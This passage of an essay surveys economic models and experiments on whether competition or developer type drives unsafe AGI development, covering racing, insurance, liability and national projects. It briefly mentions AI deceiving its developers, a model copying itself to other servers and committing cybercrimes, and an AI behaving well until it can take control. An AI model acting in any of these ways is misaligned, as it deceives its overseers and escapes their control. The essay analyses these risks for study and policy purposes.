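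Whether AGI is such a race may depend on how near it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how much longer the bomb would take, and greatly increased its spending. If developers come to know which steps remain before AGI and roughly how much computing power they need, an extra month of work will have more effect on who wins, and safety is likely to suffer just when the systems become dangerous.

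The historical examples are weaker evidence for the effect of information. American planners overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and its rivals didn't start a race. These cases fit the model's account of when states compete hard, but they are mainly about how fast states built weapons and give little evidence of how carefully they tested them.

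Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so its own caution protects it less and it chooses to be less cautious. This could apply to AGI if several companies test powerful systems before any of them finishes building AGI.

### Why careful players copy careless ones

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives the most directly relevant result on the type of developer. In its game, two or more players each develop a version of the same technology and choose how loosely to restrict it. For AI, looseness could mean how much a system may do on its own. Looser systems compete better, but at some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, a system triggers a catastrophe for everybody. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends on the loosest system anyone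 builds.

If no catastrophe happens, the players compete for a prize. Player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where N is the number of players and α measures how much a stronger system helps. If there are two players and one is 10% looser than the other, the looser one wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. Every player values a catastrophe at −1 and losing the competition at 0. Winning is worth π, which can differ from player to player. One with π = 0.1 regards a catastrophe as ten times as bad as winning is good, and one with π = 0.01 regards it as a hundred times as bad.

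Polborn shows that all the players choose the same looseness in any pure-strategy equilibrium, that is, any equilibrium in which players settle on definite choices instead of choosing at random. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that one player is stricter than the loosest player.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest system, so the stricter player's extra restrictions protect nobody, including itself.
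3. If it loosens its system to match the loosest, the chance of catastrophe stays the same and its chance of winning goes up.
4. It will therefore loosen its system, provided that it wants the prize at all.
5. The same is true of every player that is stricter than the loosest, so the choices can be stable only when all are equal.

None of these steps depends on how bad a player thinks a catastrophe would be. The player with π = 0.01 cares ten times as much about catastrophe, relative to winning, as the player with π = 0.1, but still copies it. The only exception is a player that puts no value on winning, like the physicist Arthur Compton when he first heard that an atomic bomb might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. Polborn quotes him as thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

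The players' values do affect which level they all end up at. Going beyond the common level raises the chance of catastrophe, so a player does it only if the better chance of winning is worth the danger. The player with the highest π has the most to gain, so if it is content with the common level, everyone else will be too. In this sense the most reckless player decides for the whole group. (Having no restrictions at all is also always an equilibrium, because one player cannot reduce the danger by being strict alone. Polborn follows an earlier argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium available.)

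In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. With two players and π = 0.1 for the more reckless one, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and a 42% chance when α is 30. Both players accept these risks even though they think a catastrophe would be at least ten times as bad as winning would be good. If both had π = 0.01, the chance at α = 3 would be 0.7%. Replacing the only reckless player with a careful one would therefore make the race about nine times safer, even though the two types behave alike when they compete with each other. That they behave alike shows only that a careful player does little good while a reckless one is still competing.

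The result depends on step 2, where the stricter player's restrictions protect nobody. That claim is reasonable for the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, since a smaller explosion adds no danger if a bigger one is harmless. It is less reasonable for AGI, because two systems trained in different ways could have different hidden faults, and either could cause a disaster even if the other was safe. A strict developer would then reduce the total danger by fixing its own system, so a developer that cared more about disaster would have a reason to stay stricter. Polborn's game fits better when developers use similar methods, because their systems would probably fail for the same reasons.

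Another assumption is that loosening a system costs nothing. Polborn considers what happens if x is something players have to pay for, such as investment in the technology. Players with similar values still choose the same level, but those who care much less about winning may choose a lower one. Removing an approval step from a finished AGI system costs almost nothing, whereas training a more capable system costs billions of dollars, so rivalry should make developers more alike in how they restrict their systems than in how much they invest.

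*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a related result about release timing, in which a shared disaster cancels out of the competitors' calculations because it appears in all their payoffs. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a model in which a high enough shared risk ends racing.

### What more firms and more money do

Polborn also found that two competitors are the worst case, as long as no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With many players, a slight advantage is less likely to beat all of them, so each has less reason to loosen its system. This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues, who found that extra teams usually raise the risk because the best two are closer together.

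Polborn and two colleagues reached a different conclusion a year later in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the chance of disaster given that somebody builds AGI) rises.

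Suppose an industry has 1,000 researchers. If two firms employ 500 each and assign 40% of them to safety, 200 people will have worked on the safety of the winning system. If ten firms employ 100 each and competition has pushed the safety share down to 20%, only 20 will have. This example assumes that the total number of researchers is fixed. A new firm that brings in its own money and staff takes nothing from the other firms' safety teams, although it still adds to the competition they face. If the ten firms published everything they learned about safety, the winner could use the work of all 200 safety researchers.

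The models give different results for adding a competitor because they describe different kinds of competition. In Polborn's earlier game, an additional player that is no less cautious than the rest adds no danger. In the later model, an additional firm leads all of them to spend a larger share of their resources on speed. The later model seems closer to AGI development, where safety research needs the same staff and computers as capability research. Even so, a government that broke up a leading AI company to increase competition, or merged several to reduce it, would be relying on a result that depends on the model's assumptions.

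Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda says this is because "other firms are racing." A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

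A hypothetical firm can illustrate this. It would gain $100 billion from building a safe AGI first and lose $300 billion in a disaster, whoever caused it, and the chance of disaster is 30%. The expected value of building AGI is

0.7 × $100 billion − 0.3 × $300 billion = −$20 billion

so the firm would be better off if nobody built it. But it has one rival, which will go ahead regardless at the same 30% risk. If the firm drops out, it expects to lose $90 billion. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only $55 billion, because it has half a chance of the $70 billion that the prize is worth after allowing for the risk. It stays in.

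This reasoning works only if dropping out would do little to reduce the danger. If the rival relaxed and the risk fell from 30% to below about 18%, the firm would do better to leave. The reduction needed to justify leaving depends heavily on the type of developer. One that counted everyone's losses and put the cost of a disaster at $3 trillion would leave for a reduction of just over one percentage point. But if leaving would not reduce the risk at all, even that developer would stay, however terrible it thought a disaster would be. Much of the disagreement over whether competition or the type of developer matters more is therefore about how rivals respond when one developer holds back.

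Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one developer convincingly promises to go slowly, its rivals will slow down too. The resulting race is safer and can leave every developer better off. Gan also finds that rivals slow down, but only partly, so restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

Giving every firm extra resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the conditional risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but raises the risk when there are more. One way to understand the change is that a firm that expects to benefit from AGI wants to avoid a disaster that would spoil it, whereas a firm in a crowded race is mainly trying to stop somebody else from winning. A government that restricted access to AI chips could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded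 race but more dangerous in a race between only two or three firms.

The same model gives some support to a publicly funded AGI project. In the UChicago Harris article, the economists say that a government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. To help, it would need a real chance of winning, and its sponsor would have to resist turning it into an attempt to beat another country. A public project with that aim would be another competitor, possibly more hostile than the private firms. In Polborn's earlier game, a cautious entrant would help little, because the danger there depends on the loosest system, which the entrant would soon copy.

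### Where the type of developer still matters

A developer's type most obviously affects the race through enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. They also expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter enemies, because coming second would not be much worse than winning. A militarised AGI project could have higher enmity than a company because its rival may be more hostile and losing may be worse, although companies may also fear each other if their leaders think a rival would misuse AGI.

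How much a developer fears a disaster also matters, and it affects how careful its rivals are. In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues made disasters worse for some states than for others, on the theory that democracies are more anxious than autocracies to avoid casualties. The race became safer on average as disasters became worse for the participants. But a democracy took less care when it raced an autocracy than when it raced another democracy. This partly supports the view that competition makes developers alike, since the careful state moves towards the careless one without necessarily matching it.

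Differences in belief can have a similar effect, because one overconfident developer could make everyone behave recklessly. The models generally assume that every developer knows how dangerous the technology is, but AI developers disagree widely about this. Suppose that one of the two players in Polborn's example, with π = 0.1 and α = 3, thinks the technology is a third as dangerous as it really is. It will loosen its system until it estimates the risk at 6.7%, when the real risk is 20%. The other player will loosen its own system to match, even if it knows the true risk, because being stricter would protect nobody.

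A developer with a large lead has the most freedom to act on its values. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the only drawback of safety is that a team may lose its place in the race, so any team far enough ahead chooses complete safety. Real precautions also cost money and delay sales. With a year's lead, a safety-focused company might use most of the time for tests, while an investor-driven one might release at once and collect a year of extra revenue. With a two-week lead, neither would have much time to use. The size of the lead may also affect the developer that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which participants' unsafe choices depended on their position and the earlier rounds, while their measured attitudes to risk did not predict those choices.

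However, a large lead is not always safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, is reassuring about moderate rivalries, where the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in a model cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The high-enmity case resembles Miller's example of the losing side in a war, whereas a company that is far behind would usually give up or look for another product.

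Developers might hurry even without competition. A company may think the danger is small, or that cures for diseases and great wealth are worth the risk. From the outside, it looks the same as a company that wants to slow down but is afraid to. The two should react differently to a rule that slowed all developers equally, because the frightened company would gain from it and the eager one would not. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Support for such a rule is therefore some evidence that a company feels trapped by competition, though a company that is ahead might also support it to keep its rivals from catching up.

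## The view that self-interest makes every developer careful

A company that races only because its rivals are racing still loses everything if somebody's AGI kills its staff, customers and shareholders. People who hold the third view think this is enough to keep developers careful. Generals and fund managers would die in such a disaster too, so they should also assign an enormous value to L in the inequality Δp × L > T + R.

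### Fear of one's own ruin

Rohin Shah, a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley in 2019, makes this argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He estimated very roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the far future. One of his reasons was that institutions building AI would probably be careful, because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

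Shah also expected developers to get warnings, because he thought AI would improve gradually and fail in small ways before it could fail in a fatal one. He thought an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly do so by deceiving people, and he would be surprised if nobody had caught earlier systems in lesser deceptions. He gave fairness as an example of developers responding to a problem. People noticed that AI systems were unfair, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept selling the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. Selling a system while its flaws are still being researched would be much more dangerous if the system deceived its owners. When an interviewer suggested that developers might mistake a deception for an ordinary error and then release a more powerful version, Shah had no particular argument that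 this couldn't happen.

Applied to the military, the argument is that armed forces want weapons that obey. An army that loses control of its AGI has created a new opponent, so it has a strong reason to test for disobedience. But that motive doesn't give the army a reliable way to tell whether a system will obey.

Investors have more to protect than their stake in an AI company. A pension fund usually also owns shares in banks, airlines and hundreds of other businesses that a disaster would damage. A fund with $1 billion in the AI company and $99 billion elsewhere should worry far more about a disaster than the company's founders worry about their shares, but it has much less say than they do over when the company releases a model.

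Caution can even be profitable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. This could delay a release if the likely accidents are ones that other firms would survive, but not if the likely accident is human extinction, because no firm would be left to learn from it.

### Whether a small cut in safety wins the race

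A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, challenges the idea that racing developers would always cut safety. It starts from its own simple two-player race, in which whoever puts more into speed is certain to win. A tiny cut in safety can therefore change the winner, a jump the post calls a "cliff", as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The cut adds only a tiny amount of danger, so it is worth making however bad a disaster would be.

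The post replaces the cliff with a slope, on which more effort only makes victory more likely. A developer then gains by moving resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of building a safe AGI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

The last term is the developer's expected payoff if it wins minus its expected payoff if a rival wins, allowing for the chance that the winner's AGI is unsafe.

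For example, suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of building a safe AGI. One of them values its own safe AGI at 100 and its rival's at 60, so its relative loss is 40%. By cutting its tests, it could raise its chance of winning to 55%, a relative rise of 10%, but its chance of building a safe AGI would drop to 76%, a relative fall of 5%. The ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.5, which is more than the relative loss of 0.4, so it keeps the tests. If the same cut raised its chance of winning to 60%, the ratio would be 0.25 and it would cut the tests.

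A developer that faces a much more careful rival may not want to win. If its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 90% chance, winning is worth 50 to it and losing is worth 54. It should spend more on safety even if this helps the rival.

A reckless rival has the opposite effect. The post got this case wrong, and a reader corrected it in the comments. The corrected version assumes that a developer doesn't mind who builds a safe AGI, and that its chance of winning rises steadily towards 50% as it becomes as reckless as its rival. Under these assumptions, it should cut safety whenever its chance of winning is below 25%. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AGI would be safe, while the rival's AGI has only a 20% chance of being safe. If it cuts its own safety to about 58%, it wins 25% of the time, and the overall chance of a safe AGI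 rises from 26% to 29%. So a developer can have good reason to cut safety even if it cares only about avoiding disaster, provided that the rival doesn't respond.

It is more realistic to expect gradual rewards than one large reward at the end, but that doesn't show that developers will be careful. One commenter argued that the pressure comes mainly from a long series of small rewards. A company has to show something profitable before it can hire a hundred researchers, so each slightly stronger model funds the next. The company can be under pressure to hurry at every stage without ever being close to a final victory.

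### When two firms hold each other back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and they ignore the harm it would do to everyone else.

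Some invented numbers show how the firms behave. A firm that develops at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. When the yearly risk is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms get, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

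| Yearly risk if a firm gets ahead of safety research | What the firms do, starting level with each other and with safety research |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They cannot sustain the safe pace, because racing pays each of them more |
| 5% to 10% | They may keep to the safe pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can sustain the safe pace, and always racing no longer pays, even against a rival that always races |

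A large enough shared danger can restrain firms that care only about themselves. But a risk too low to restrain them may still be terrible for the public. If the yearly risk is 4%, the firms race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about one in three.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both kept to the safe pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

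When safety research is already far behind, the leader keeps racing even if the risk is high, because its existing technology would stay dangerous during a pause and it would lose years of growth waiting for safety research to catch up. Self-interest therefore restrains firms best if they begin to slow down before they have built anything very dangerous.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. If a firm's rival can see only its released models, the firm can race in secret and build up a lead before the rival responds. In the invented example, with future profits discounted at 15% a year and a yearly risk of 5.5%, firms keep to the safe pace only if each discovers the other's progress within about a year. At a yearly risk of 7.5%, they keep to it even with a delay of about six years, because racing is more dangerous to the firm that does it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that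 firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models. An evaluator would therefore be useful even to a company that cared only about profit, as long as its rival had one too.

Firms also have to believe that their rivals are willing to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even though two rational firms would rather stop together. Faster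 detection doesn't always help, because it lets a firm prove sooner that it has stopped but also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

### How a shared disaster can drop out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* most directly challenges this view. It describes a "suicide region", where a developer releases an AGI even though it expects the release to do it more harm than good.

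Two rival powers are each ready to release an AGI. It costs I to release, and it works safely with probability π. If it does, the winner gains V and the loser gets nothing. If it doesn't, each of them suffers a loss of D. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
2. Coming second is worth −(1 − π)D, because the winner's disaster hits the loser just as hard.
3. The difference between the two is πV − I.
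4. D has cancelled out, so each power wants to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad a disaster would be.

Suppose that two powers are racing to release AGI. A safe AGI is worth $400 billion to whichever goes first, a release costs $100 billion, a disaster would cost each power $2 trillion, and the chance of safety is 80%. The first power has an expected gain of $320 billion from a safe AGI, an expected loss of $400 billion from a disaster, and a release cost of $100 billion, for a net expected loss of $180 billion. The second has an expected loss of $400 billion. Both powers therefore try to go first, although both would be better off if neither released anything.

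With these figures, the suicide region covers any AGI worth between $125 billion and $625 billion. If a disaster would cost each side $10 trillion, the upper limit rises to about $2.6 trillion. A worse disaster makes racing less rational for the two powers together, but it doesn't make either less willing to race. Firms in the crowded race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model keep racing for much the same reason.

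The argument depends on step 2, which assumes that if one power waits, the other goes ahead. But both might wait, and the size of the disaster, D, stops mattering completely only if each side is certain that the other won't wait. In the example with a $2 trillion disaster, waiting is better than going first if there is more than a 55% chance that the rival will wait too. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, an 11% chance is enough.

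The paper illustrates this with a comparison to nuclear weapons. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive because its enemy fears retaliation, so a worse war makes both sides less willing to strike. The paper also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of going first. Players in that model choose before the race starts, whereas in the suicide region each assumes that the other is already racing. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms respond to each other throughout, which is why fear of disaster can restrain them.

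Confidence in one's own safety work makes the problem worse. If a power thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, coming second adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster. If a disaster would cost $2 trillion, avoiding that added risk is worth $200 billion to it. That exceeds the $100 billion cost of release, so the power would rather go first even if the AGI were worth nothing. The paper calls this $200 billion a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the cost of a disaster, so the developers most afraid of disaster can be the most eager to win, as long as they believe they are the safest.

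### Whether the winner would take everything

The other important assumption is that the loser gets nothing. A reader who had summarised the 2018 post for an AI alignment newsletter doubted this. They expected several developers to share the market, and thought one that wasn't first could still capture a lot of value. Shah's view that progress will be gradual supports this, because a rival a few months behind would have a slightly weaker system rather than a useless one. So far, the AI business fits this picture better. According to figures collected in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), OpenAI's revenue grew from about $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its younger rival Anthropic reached a yearly rate of about $2 billion.

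Whether a developer that loses the race to AGI could catch up depends mainly on how much AGI speeds up further research. If it makes the leader's progress ten times faster, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. The loser could catch up if progress still has to wait for factories, experiments and customers. A defence ministry may race in either case, because it acts on what it believes about AGI and may think it too risky to assume that it could catch up.

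If the sceptics are right, the suicide region shrinks. In the $2 trillion example, it disappears when the loser expects to get 44% of the value of a safe AGI. Developers could also bring this about by agreeing in advance to share the winner's gains. The paper recommends such an agreement. It also recommends making a developer that causes a disaster liable for it, because a penalty that falls only on the developer responsible doesn't cancel out.

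### Lawsuits, customers and insurance

Companies have more ordinary reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. These work better against some accidents than others. Trout classifies accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are, and gives examples from AI:

| | The victims are customers | The victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer acts on a model's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
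| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a fault into a major platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Market pressure works best against frequent harm to customers. Buyers notice it and go elsewhere, so the company has a reason to fix the problem even if nobody sues. Outsiders harmed by a product they don't buy can't take their business elsewhere, so they depend on the courts or the government. If accidents are also rare, the company may go years without one and conclude that it is careful enough.

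A court can't make a company pay more than it has. Trout considered which companies could pay a $20 billion claim, choosing that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid, but the claim would probably have bankrupted most AI start-ups. Anthropic has since raised several times that amount by selling shares. But a disaster could cost trillions of dollars, more than any AI company could pay.

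The threat of bankruptcy can make a company more or less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners lose their future profits as well as their present assets if the company fails. They may take more care than society needs if they think a lawsuit is the most likely cause of failure, but they cut spending on safety if they think the most likely cause is weak sales. The second case fits an AI start-up that is losing money and needs a better model by spring to attract its next investors.

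Companies that fear regulation also have to worry about each other's accidents. Trout compares the situation with Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A comparable AI accident could damage every developer's reputation, so the industry has a strong interest in preventing one. But a company that cuts back on testing keeps all the savings and bears only part of the damage. Companies also have less reason to fund safety research, because rivals can copy the results without paying for them.

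Insurance could make companies pay for the risk of rare disasters in advance. A company with a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage would pay about $100 million a year, and less if it reduced the danger. This hardly happens now. According to Trout, existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents but almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on each claim.

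Trout wants governments to require the leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would not care which developer won the race, and it could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, as American car insurers pay for crash tests. Premiums alone would not remove the advantage of being first, so the insurer would also have to set safety rules and refuse to cover developers that broke them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund his research.

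Nobody can insure against human extinction, because no one would be left to claim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless contains an argument that liability could help prevent it. A developer releasing an AGI doesn't know whether a hidden fault would cause a small disaster or extinction, so its precautions against disasters it could be sued for also guard against extinction. This is plausible if the same faults could cause both, but less so for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, since the developer could fix every fault that had led to a lawsuit and still miss that one.

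### Only the risk that developers believe in

All of these incentives depend on what developers believe about the risk. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can restrain each other if the yearly risk is 12%. If both think it is 4%, they race, even though a disaster would ruin them. Leaders of young companies are likely to underestimate the risk in this way. Trout cites research showing that people often treat very small chances as zero and think they are less exposed to a danger than others are. Firms in older industries, which have lived through disasters, tend to manage such risks better.

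A developer who accepts Shah's reasons for thinking that AI will probably be safe has less reason to take the care that helps make it safe. His argument therefore works best if developers are more worried about safety than its supporters are.

Self-interest also gives developers only limited reason to be careful when they judge the risk correctly. An executive who releases an AGI with a 1% chance of causing extinction accepts a 1% chance of his own death, about the same risk that some mountaineers accept to reach a summit. He might accept that risk in return for great wealth and better medicine. If he is purely selfish, he gives no weight to the deaths of the other eight billion people who would share the risk.

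### Whether one government project would be safer

If self-interest fails to make developers careful mainly because they have rivals, a government could try to remove those rivals. It might merge the country's leading AI companies into one project, or take over their most advanced work. The project would have no close domestic competitor, so it could use its lead for testing. It could put all the safety researchers to work on the same system and guard its technology better than several companies could.

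Gan's model suggests that this could make a great difference. It covers the period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that suited them jointly, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 6%. If each lab still chose its own speed but there was no prize for finishing first, the chance would be about 12%. Fear of its own ruin would then make each lab very slow, although it would still ignore its rivals' losses. (The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to it. When he started from 25% instead, removing the prize still closed 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule.)

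In Gan's equations, one lab with no rivals behaves exactly like three labs under the common rule. But a national project would probably have a foreign rival. Keeping his other figures the same, the equations show how much an extra month of delay must improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe before a developer accepts it:

| Developers in the race | Improvement needed, as a share of the existing chance |
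|---|---|
| Three equal labs | About 9% |
| One national project and one equal foreign rival | About 5% |
| One project with no rival | About 0.25% |

With three labs, for example, a month of delay would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to more than 54%. The national project would be more willing to wait, but most of the pressure to hurry would remain. That pressure could increase, because the foreign government might take the merger as a sign that the race had become military and start a bigger project of its own. The two players in the suicide region are sovereign powers, so a merger of American companies that provoked a merged Chinese project would create the situation the paper warns of.

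A classified project would also take longer to reveal its progress to foreign rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a longer delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Researchers elsewhere would learn less from the small failures that Shah expects to come first. A government project would have no customers to lose, and governments can often protect themselves from lawsuits. If its leaders chose a poor testing method, there might be no other domestic team advanced enough to discover the mistake.

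The project would also concentrate power, because whoever controlled it could use the country's only AGI against political opponents, and private companies would have nothing comparable to help anyone resist. Fear of such deliberate misuse could cause a serious mistake, though the misuse itself is not one in the sense used here. A foreign government that expected the winner to dominate it would see losing as almost as bad as a disaster, and would take greater risks to avoid losing.

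Several proposals for AI developers in general could make such a project safer. Bostrom's suggestion that outsiders help supervise a developer's plans would partly make up for the loss of competitors and customers, especially if the outsiders reported to the legislature as well as to the officials in charge. Saunders's written conditions for stopping would make it harder for a new administration to turn a safety project into a race. An evaluator trusted by both countries could tell each how far the other had got without revealing the other's methods. The government could also promise other countries a share of the benefits, so they had less to fear from coming second. In the $2 trillion example, the share would have to be 44%, which a government that started the project to win would find very hard to offer.

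## What people and industries do when they race

In race models, players work out their best move and make it. Real people also copy each other, stick to habits and misjudge their rivals, so competition could affect their caution more or less than the models predict. Researchers can't run an AGI race as an experiment, but some have staged a small race for money, and others have studied scientists who compete to publish and airlines that run short of cash.

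### A laboratory race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. An Unsafe player got 2.4 units against a Safe rival, who got 0.6. Two Unsafe players got 2 each, and two Safe players got 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

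The danger in Unsafe development was that the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60% chance of ending with nothing. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules imply these average earnings in a nine-round race, shown beside what participants did from the second round onwards:

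| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 109 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 103 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 99 units | 56% |

A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and it raised a player's expected earnings by about two-thirds even at the highest risk. Two players who both always chose Unsafe would do very badly at 60% or 90% risk. At 10%, they would do slightly better than two players who always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe in that group was hardly reckless.

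Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that participants would be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The results supported neither. Participants did choose Unsafe more often at a maximum risk of 10%, but the experimenters added that group later, and its members differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

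In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a simple analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. In a more complicated analysis, players who were behind chose it more often, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this effect was statistically significant only if the analysis also accounted for first-round choices.

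Exploratory findings deserve less trust than successful predictions because researchers who try enough explanations will find one that fits by luck. In the type of analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, even the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a repeated game. If Ann keeps choosing Unsafe and Bob starts to copy her, many of Ann's later Unsafe moves will follow one of Bob's, although Bob didn't cause them. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

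The experiment also put only the winner at risk of a setback, whereas an AGI disaster could kill the loser too. It is hard to tell which way this difference would change behaviour. Real developers might be more careful than people playing for £2, because their lives would be at stake. But participants could remove all risk to themselves by choosing Safe in every round, and a developer cannot do that while a rival is still racing.

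### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists race for credit by working out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the attention. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition makes scientists in this field careless. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. The scores measure how well a team did its work, regardless of how important the protein is, and the team cannot manipulate them.

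Hill and Stein counted a protein as raced if a second team had already deposited a near-identical one when the first team's result became public. About 8% of new structures from university and company laboratories met this test. The count would miss scientists who may hurry because of a rival they only imagine, so Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using facts known beforehand, such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They expected the most promising proteins to draw the most rivals.

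Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The proteins with more predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Laboratories finished them about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter. Most of this quality gap remained when Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead scientist. Careless scientists choosing promising proteins therefore cannot explain much of the gap, which supports the view that pressure matters more than character.

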